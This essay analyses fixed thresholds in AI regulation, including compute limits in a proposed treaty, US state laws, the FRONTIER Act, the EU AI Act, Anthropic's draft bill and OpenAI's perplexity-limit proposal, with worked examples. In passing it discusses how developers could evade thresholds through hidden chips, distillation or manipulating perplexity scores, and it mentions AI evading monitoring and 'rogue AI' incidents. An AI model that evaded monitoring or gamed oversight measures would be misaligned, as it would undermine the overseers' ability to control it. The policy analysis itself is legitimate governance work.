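Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They argue for a low limit because they think one set too high could be catastrophic. This uncertainty would also make a ban on "dangerous" training hard to apply, since neither a developer nor an inspector could tell beforehand which runs it covered. The two leading countries don't trust each other, so each would want a limit it could check for itself.

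The limit is low enough to stop new general-purpose models of ordinary size. The researchers estimate that the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times the permitted amount, respectively. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but the researchers accept that the world would lose useful technology.

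The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade monitoring easily, but could not soon complete a prohibited run.

Better methods would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today, and after a little over four years what takes 10^26. After two years of such progress, the 16 hidden chips could match today's forbidden run in about 200 days. A single invention can also reduce the operations needed, as the transformer, the design behind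 current language models, did by a factor of about seven.

The draft has two answers to this. Governments could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards, and a small council, at first only the United States and China, would hold the power to do so, so that few governments would have to agree. Both would still have to agree, though, and the American position in 1991 shows that one unwilling party can block a change. Under the draft, a deadlock would also weaken the limit, because each year without agreement would let developers build models about as capable as if the limit had tripled.

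The second answer is to restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is an open term, which the proposal would leave the coalition to define. Inspectors could check that approved training runs used only methods from a list, which would make part of the duty as definite as the chemical schedules. But an official would still have to decide whether a mathematician's paper on faster algorithms counts as forbidden research. The conditions for ending the halt are open as well. One might be that researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in controlling AI.

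The draft also can't do without inspection, unlike the 1963 treaty. A large training run resembles an underground test more than an atmospheric one, because an outsider may see the building and its power supply but can't count the operations inside. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would rely on intelligence agencies, power records and whistleblowers to find hidden chips. Khrushchev refused three visits a year, but Scher and colleagues think leaders would accept far more once they understood the danger. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest building up to the full treaty in stages.

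The proposal also responds to the objection that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree that it could, but argue that a company or state in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Their argument depends on how likely superintelligence is, and readers who doubt that it is likely will mainly see the harm of the surveillance.

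Another objection is that the draft is too permissive, because a country that kept its chips could leave the treaty and train a powerful model before anyone stopped it. Destroying the chips would give other governments perhaps a decade to respond, but people would lose the AI services that run on them. The researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring. They also warn that a new approach to AI might need far less computing power than current methods, which would make both the training limit and the chip limit much less effective.

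## What has happened to fixed compute thresholds in AI law

Scher and colleagues propose a threshold of 10^24 operations. Three American states have set theirs at 10^26, a hundred times higher. That figure dates from October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, calls the order's threshold the first in practice. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model then on the market had used that much compute.

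The drafters meant the number to apply only until the Commerce Department had defined better technical conditions for reporting. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before the department had replaced the figure. The first released model to exceed the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month, too late for anyone to learn from experience under the order whether the threshold was set at a sensible level.

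### Why 10^26

No study had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and it is hard to see how one could have. As training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. The law-journal article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose small versions could hardly add or subtract until scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from marking answers right or wrong, with no partial credit. But legislators often care about that kind of result, such as whether a model's instructions for building a weapon would work. Someone drafting a law in 2023 could forecast roughly how well a model trained with 10^26 operations would predict text, but not what it would be able to do.

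The drafter could still set the threshold in relation to existing models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* sets out the case for putting it above the compute used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and below what the next generation is likely to use. Every model that crosses it would be tested for dangerous abilities, and the threshold would be raised each time a generation is found to have none. On this view, 10^26 is a guess about when the next generation will arrive.

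State legislatures adopted the threshold without the plan for changing it. California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, used a compute threshold to define the models it covered. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and questioned whether the cost and number of computations were the right test. California's later law, SB 53, still defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act had a similar threshold with two additions, but in March 2026 the state dropped both and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a bipartisan draft in the US House, the Great American AI Act, use the same definition.

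Copying an existing compute threshold saved each legislature the work of finding its own. It also helped companies, because a developer that sells in all three states has to work out only once whether a model is covered. A shared threshold is convenient even if it is set at the wrong level, but it is also harder to change, because a state that changes it alone gives up the uniformity. The 100 ml limit on liquids in hand luggage was hard to change for the same reason.

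One of New York's discarded additions, a minimum training cost, could also go out of date. The original act covered only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that training run costs $139 million and the model is covered, but if the price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and the model is not covered. The other discarded addition covered models distilled from larger ones, and dropping it left a gap in the act's coverage.

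### Drift in two directions

Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10^27 already, ten times that level.

Maldonado concludes that the threshold is becoming over-inclusive, since lawmakers meant it for a handful of systems. Developers of the other models above it will have to write risk frameworks and reports for models that pose no danger of catastrophe. California reduces this burden by applying its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so having 200 models above the threshold would not necessarily put 200 companies under those rules.

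The conclusion also depends on the threshold's purpose. The same question arose with the 55 mph speed limit, which suited saving fuel better than safety. If the purpose is to pick out the most advanced models of the day, 200 models is too many, and the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute. But the state laws also aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define as mass casualties or damage of around a billion dollars. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will be no safer in 2030 because 200 others can do the same. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

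The size of the fall is easy to work out. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months. After t months, a line that started in the right place is too high by a factor of

2^(t/h)

which reaches ten after about 3.3h months. The law-journal article cites research that puts h at nine months for language models. Scher and colleagues' estimate, a fall to a third each year, makes h about 7.6 months. The table takes the 2023 line as correct on the day Biden signed the order.

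| Time for needed compute to halve | Line is ten times too high after | Error by December 2026 | Compute that then matches 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 30 months | about 18 times too high | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 7.6 months | 25 months | about 30 times too high | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Progress may since have become faster than either estimate. If h fell to four months, the next tenfold error would take only 13 months.

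By December 2026, a threshold that followed the leading models would be about 10^27. A threshold that marked the original level of ability would be 5.7 × 10^24 on the slower estimate, about 175 times lower. The statutory figure is between them, too low to follow the leading models and too high to mark the original level of ability. No single number could have served both purposes for long.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that also republished the law-journal article, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that stops serving the rule's purpose, because of careless drafting or because the technology changes. The usual remedy is to keep the proxy up to date. California requires an annual reassessment of its definition, and Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition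 based on dangerous abilities and revise it regularly. But reassessment only helps if the people doing it know which purpose comes first, because otherwise they can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### Ability that training compute misses

The halving calculation assumes that developers build each model from scratch, but they can also start from an existing one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one takes 5 × 10^24, the small one is at one-twentieth of the threshold but may have much of the large one's ability. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely or by removing some of them. The original's training compute arguably counts toward the shrunken copy's total, since those operations produced the copy's parameters. That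 is harder to argue for a distilled model, whose parameters are new.

Distillation matters most when someone other than the original developer does it. A large company that distils its own model is usually covered already because of the original model, but a small company that trains on the answers of another developer's model may stay well below the compute threshold.

Reasoning models pose a different problem because they use much of their compute when answering, working through intermediate steps before they reply. A threshold on training compute counts none of this. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but according to the law-journal article, a popular model's answers to all its users can together use many times its training compute. Two models with identical training can also differ in ability because one is allowed to work longer on each question.

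There is no agreed way to count even the training total. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The model is under a 10^26 threshold by the usual count but over it if both stages are included. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A legislature can make the line bright again with rules like these, but a bill that copies only the number leaves developers to guess what counts toward it.

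### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Transformer, an AI policy publication, called compute an imperfect proxy a month after the veto of SB 1047, and said it would be foolish to let the threshold alone decide whether a company may release a model. It proposed using compute to choose which models to test, then using the test results to decide whether to impose any restrictions. The law-journal article similarly recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it.

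Timing is a large part of the case for compute thresholds. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take. But other possible filters, such as the number of users or the model's demonstrated effects, are unknown until after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Critics of compute thresholds usually prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly. That requires testing every model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 2,000 models a year, 30 of them above the threshold, and that fully testing a model costs $2 million. Testing the 30 costs $60 million, and testing all 2,000 costs $4 billion. If the extra tests found one dangerous model a year that the threshold had missed, they would be worth the money only if finding it prevented more than $3.94 billion of harm. Small companies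 would also pay most of the cost, which is Transformer's main objection.

The same figures also support a lower threshold. Suppose moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 brought in another 120 models. Testing them would cost $240 million, about a sixteenth of the cost of testing everything below the old threshold, and dangerous models are probably more common just under that threshold than far below it. A threshold that triggers only a test should err on the low side, because wrongly including a model costs its developer $2 million, while a missed model is not examined. Erring low was much worse with Congress's weight thresholds for crack, because crossing one led straight to a prison sentence.

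The filter defence also depends on what the tests find. In 2024 Transformer wrote that models gave an amateur trying to build a biological weapon little more help than a Google search would, and that regulators could raise the threshold if the next generation also proved harmless. That condition has become harder to meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a summer of incidents involving rogue AI. A legislature that raised its threshold simply because many models had crossed it would be acting without the evidence of harmlessness that was supposed to justify the change.

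Reasoning models were already the obvious weak point of compute thresholds in 2024. Transformer suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering, or extending the law to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It called the last option "a bit of a fudge". Anyone applying it would have to decide how similar a model must be, much as American courts have had to do when comparing drugs.

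### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, published a framework for regulating advanced AI. Anthropic recommended covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic conceded that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on abilities might then make sense.

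A threshold of 10^25 is nominally ten times as strict as the states' figure. But if the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a threshold that was right at 10^26 in October 2023 should have fallen to 10^25 by about April 2026. On that assumption, Anthropic was roughly restoring the original threshold. Without further changes, the new threshold would be ten times too high by the end of 2028.

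On October 16, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied the next day by asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks thought some of the ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he argued that small developers would find the costs harder to bear than large ones would. EconoTimes, which reported those remarks,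 put the proposed threshold about 100 times below the leading models.

Sacks has a point about a test based on compute alone, because at $2 a chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. The framework addresses this by also including a size test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the criteria would cover only a small number of companies. According to 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, only five currently meet both parts: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

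But Sacks said "eventually", and the size test will cover more companies over time because Anthropic would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for the industry's growth. A start-up that earns $50 million from AI and doubles its revenue every year would cross the threshold in a little over three years. Few people would still call it a start-up by then, but its models might be far behind the leading ones. Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly about the threshold's purpose. Sacks judges it by its distance from the frontier, while Anthropic's framework is based on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A company could therefore qualify for regulation under Anthropic's test while still being exempt under Sacks's.

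Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side. Their objections hardly concerned compute and focused on what would happen after a model was covered. Hashim reports that outside evaluators would certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

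The draft also set a level of harm. 陈 describes a "foreseeable and imminent" risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. 陈 adds that no AI accident disclosed so far would have reached that level. This suggests that the power might rarely be used, though it isn't a decisive objection, since the aim is to act before the harm occurs. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken this number, too, directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who strongly opposed the draft, regards the figure as an old political compromise between people who wanted it lower and companies that wanted it higher.

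Hashim called the draft "remarkably rigid," which is the criticism most relevant to the choice between rules and standards. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would displace many of the state laws, so only Congress could strengthen the regime. Anthropic had proposed in its own framework that an agency keep guidance current, with safeguards against too much discretion. Cimino defended a demanding test for blocking models because the power to block one is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the test should not be so strict that the power is never used. He also promised to revise the language on state laws. A company that fears an unfriendly administration has good reason to want fixed terms, but the public has to live with those terms as the technology changes, and Congress can be slow to update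 them. It took nearly 24 years to correct the weight thresholds for crack cocaine sentences.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Compute thresholds measure what goes into a model, but in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit based on something closer to its output. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommended comparing models by how well they predict text. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they wanted AI companies to agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards.

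To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and lower is better. On OpenAI's test text, its 2024 model GPT-4o scored about 0.904. Taking natural logarithms, as is usual, that corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token. A score of 0.70 corresponds to 50%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, but doesn't know what they will be.

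A perplexity threshold is attractive because better training methods don't make it obsolete the way they do a compute threshold. A model that reaches 0.70 with a tenth of the compute still scores 0.70. One reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was that perplexity is a much better measure than compute because efficiency appears to be a large part of recent progress.

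OpenAI's figures also suggest how quickly a fixed threshold can now become outdated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate, but takes about seven weeks at the new one. Larger training runs may account for some of the acceleration, so it doesn't give a new value for h, but it is a reason to doubt that nine months is still right.

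A shared limit on log-perplexity would require the companies to measure it the same way, and they don't. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the second 0.76, so the second looks far more advanced. Dividing the loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text, which someone would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it.

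Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and named three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The drawbacks concern what loss leaves out, how easily a developer could shift it, and how companies would respond to a binding limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, because testers measure it when pre-training ends. The scores below, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with an index of overall ability, where higher is better.

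| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

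So a perplexity limit also allows more capable models over time, and Ivanov estimated how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, those built on pre-trained models of equal perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace, and a year's progress would take a little under two years. Ivanov doubts that the same rate would hold exactly, especially once a cap left companies no way to improve their models except at fixed perplexity.

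A developer could also shift the score by changing how it sets up training or formats the test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Suppose one token in 200 contains a z, and the model gives these tokens so little probability that each adds 50 to the total loss. This raises the average loss per token by 0.25, so a model that would have scored 0.70 scores 0.95, worse than GPT-4o, though it is almost as useful as before. A compute threshold is more robust here, because a developer can't make 10^26 operations look like fewer without hiding some of them.

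Kaplan also worried that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable. Anthropic also warned in its reply, Lorica reports, that companies could use the pause to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues still thought a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development, and would use it only alongside them. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than they would if he had proposed perplexity alone.

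The condition for passing a limit would be harder to define than the limit itself. Pachocki would hold companies at each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Until someone specifies how good that successor has to be, each company would judge for itself whether it had met the condition, as governments do with the open terms of treaties. Kaplan would watch AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. But there is no agreed unit yet for evading monitoring, and a legislature in a hurry would find it much easier to copy the 10^26 threshold.

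## AI statutes that join a fixed trigger to an open duty

A legislature that copies the 10^26 threshold must still decide what developers above it have to do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, uses numbers to define which companies it covers and open wording to set how safe their models must be. It also contains most of the devices drafters use to make a fixed threshold less rigid.

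The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, worked fast. They released a broader draft a few weeks after an Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft was out by June 4, when Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors then reworked the frontier provisions over seven weeks of outside comment, Capitol Releases reports. The comments changed the bill enough that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft for overriding too much state law, endorsed the July version.

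### Tiers of company

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The bill sorts developers of these models by size and adds duties at each tier.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
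| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

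Tiers reduce over-inclusion. A small laboratory that trains one very large model must publish a report but doesn't have to pay for an audit. But tiers also increase under-inclusion, because a company can stay out of a higher tier by failing just one of its conditions. A company that spent $20 billion of its investors' money on training and sold nothing would have no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier. Because the report is due only when a developer releases a model, this company could use a powerful model internally for years without publishing anything. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the government could still order it to stop.

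Drafters can choose a dollar threshold quickly, but defining exactly what counts toward it takes longer. The bill adds a company's spending to that of its affiliates, which stops a developer from splitting itself up to stay under the threshold. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The usual legal wording is "directly or indirectly", which the drafters seem to have left out by mistake.

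The drafters also made a mistake in the references to the main threshold. The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter, so the power to change the compute figure applies to "subsection (l) of section 2", which doesn't exist. L is the twelfth letter and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition, so a court could probably work out what Congress meant. But a fixed rule depends on its exact wording far more than a duty of reasonable care does, and seven weeks was not enough time to get that wording right.

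### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the trigger for regulating an AI developer should be based on the company as a whole. They suggested using annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative threshold.

One argument for basing the trigger on a large developer's total spending is that training compute doesn't capture the ability models gain through reasoning and distillation. Total spending covers those methods as well as training runs, so switching methods doesn't take the developer outside the law.

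A thief can steal a model's parameters before its release, and a company can misuse a model that it never sells. Both risks depend on the company's security, staff and internal rules, which are much the same for all its models. A law that regulates each model separately also has to say when a modified version counts as a new one. The FRONTIER Act leaves that to an official, who would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification".

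A company-based trigger misses the small developer that makes something dangerous cheaply. Spending thresholds also go out of date in the same direction as compute thresholds, since a fixed sum buys more capability every year. They are harder to avoid, though, because a company would have to cut its whole research budget rather than trim one training run by a few per cent, and it will usually prefer to obey the law. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window makes avoidance harder still, because past spending counts for three years.

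The bill's upper tiers use Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years, about a third of their illustrative rate. But the bill applies this size test only to companies that have crossed the 10^26 threshold, so it keeps the weakness they wanted to avoid. A large company that stayed just below 10^26 and gained its ability in other ways would have no duties under the bill.

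### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The bill sets different tests for companies in its two upper tiers. A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. This is close to applying a rule because the company wrote the framework beforehand, although it also chose most of the framework's contents. A very large developer's verifier must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

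Good enough means that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill uses the same dollar and casualty figures for a catastrophe as Anthropic's later draft. It sets no figures for the benefits and doesn't specify whether the company's own profits count.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks the worst incident would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of that incident is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The comparison also favours popular products. A model worth $100 billion to its users would pass at any risk below 10%, though few people would accept a risk near that level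 for a trillion-dollar disaster.

The open wording lets verifiers consider new dangers as soon as they appear, whereas a fixed list of required tests would miss any that nobody had thought of in 2026. The official who licenses verifiers must also revoke a licence if new technology makes the holder's methods obsolete, which gives verifiers a reason to keep the standard's content current. Other pressures to do so are weak, because the developer hires the verifier and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe.

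### Orders that expire

The bill's emergency power depends on an even more open phrase. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. The risk of a disaster in ten years is arguably "present" today, so the definition could make "imminent" mean very little. A court might restore the word's ordinary meaning, but until then the Secretary could act on a broad reading.

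Fixed time limits constrain this power. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings based on the facts at that time. The government could therefore halt a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make new findings.

Expiry reduces over-inclusion by limiting how long a mistaken order can last. Drafters can write an expiry clause quickly because choosing a limit of 45 days requires no knowledge of AI. But an order can lapse while the danger remains, and the bill's deadlines leave little margin. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue one only while the provisional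 order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. So if the hearing decision slipped to day 46, the government would lose the power to stop that model until the facts changed materially.

The emergency clauses deal with copies more carefully than the 10^26 definition does. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers compressed or fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an unconnected person abroad who had already collected the model's answers could keep using them.

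The sponsors' first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, after which Congress would have had to renew the override or let the states act again. The July bill overrode fewer state laws but had no end date. A narrow permanent clause does less harm if it is right, but if the drafters misjudged its scope, nothing forces Congress to revisit it.

### The European presumption

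The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its training data, test results and number of users.

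This design can correct both errors. The developer of a huge but harmless model can argue that it should be exempt, and the Commission can extend the duties to a small but dangerous one. Most developers can still tell from the number whether they are covered. But whenever someone disputes the presumption, an official must decide whether the model is dangerous, and the company making the argument knows far more about the model than the official does.

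Negotiators settled the EU AI Act's compute threshold in a hurry. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the following year, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding duties for the models behind such products. EU governments and the European Parliament reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. The threshold was a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, issued less than six weeks earlier. Like the American figure, it reflected the models that existed at the time. The Commission explained that it covered the most advanced ones, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

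Drafters can write a presumption in one sentence if they already know what the number stands for, as the European drafters did. Without an underlying test, a developer asking for an exception has no way to show that it qualifies. Diver had similar trouble wording an exception for fit older pilots.

### Who may move the number

Most of these drafters expected their figure to go out of date and assigned someone to review it. Their statutes differ on what happens if the legislature then does nothing.

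| Law or bill | Who starts a change | What the legislature must do | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Nothing, though Parliament or the member states can object | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Nothing | Up only |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Department of Technology | Pass a new law | Up or down |
| A 2025 US Senate bill | Secretary of Energy | Approve the change by joint resolution | Not limited to increases |

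The last of these comes from Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*, which notes that lawmakers had reserved the decision for themselves. That protects companies from an overreaching official, but if Congress deadlocks, the old number stays in force, whereas in Europe a deadlock lets the new number take effect.

The FRONTIER Act's updating clause requires the official to avoid both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. The official must set each threshold so that the law covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Yet the official may only raise the thresholds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers" whose activities are dangerous, but raising a threshold can't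 bring any new developers under the law.

The clause therefore corrects only over-inclusion, while better training methods cause under-inclusion. Reviews come every two years, and any change takes effect at least 180 days later. On the previous section's slower estimate of progress, a threshold that marks a fixed level of ability becomes ten times too high in those 30 months. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that no official could extend the law to them, a fair concern when violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. But unlike the crack weights and the banned dogs, which were easy to tighten and hard to loosen, this threshold can be loosened by regulation and tightened only by an Act of Congress.

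The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, but the Act doesn't settle which it should do. The Act defines "systemic risk" by reference to the most advanced models. This favours raising the threshold, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, many of them no longer among the most advanced. But the Commission must also consider algorithmic improvements, which favours lowering it. In guidelines published that July, the Commission kept the threshold and clarified how developers should count compute towards it, but didn't decide whether it was set at the right level.

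California's first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department must prefer simple definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, so the law favors fixed numbers. The department must also consider federal definitions. If Congress copied 10^26 from California and California then deferred to Congress, each could cite the other for a figure that neither had examined.

Delegation is quick to write because a single clause can give an official the power to change the threshold. An official who shares the law's purpose can correct a badly chosen threshold within months, but an unsympathetic one can raise it until the law covers nobody.

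### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, while regulators watch closely how developers comply and quickly build expertise. Regulators would then turn the principles into specific rules as everyone learns which practices work.

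The proposal assumed, reasonably at the time, that people understood the risks poorly, that safety practices were still new, and that developers were best placed to improve them. Schuett and colleagues accepted that principles are harder to enforce and give companies less certainty. But they thought early rules would be worse, because the rules would soon be out of date and companies would focus on formal compliance instead of reducing risks.

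Later laws were more consistent in stating broad duties than in providing ways to turn them into specific rules. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice filled in much of the detail in July 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so developers write most of the content themselves. But California's law sets no date by which any of that content must become a rule and gives no official the job of judging whether a framework is good enough, so its duties can stay open indefinitely.

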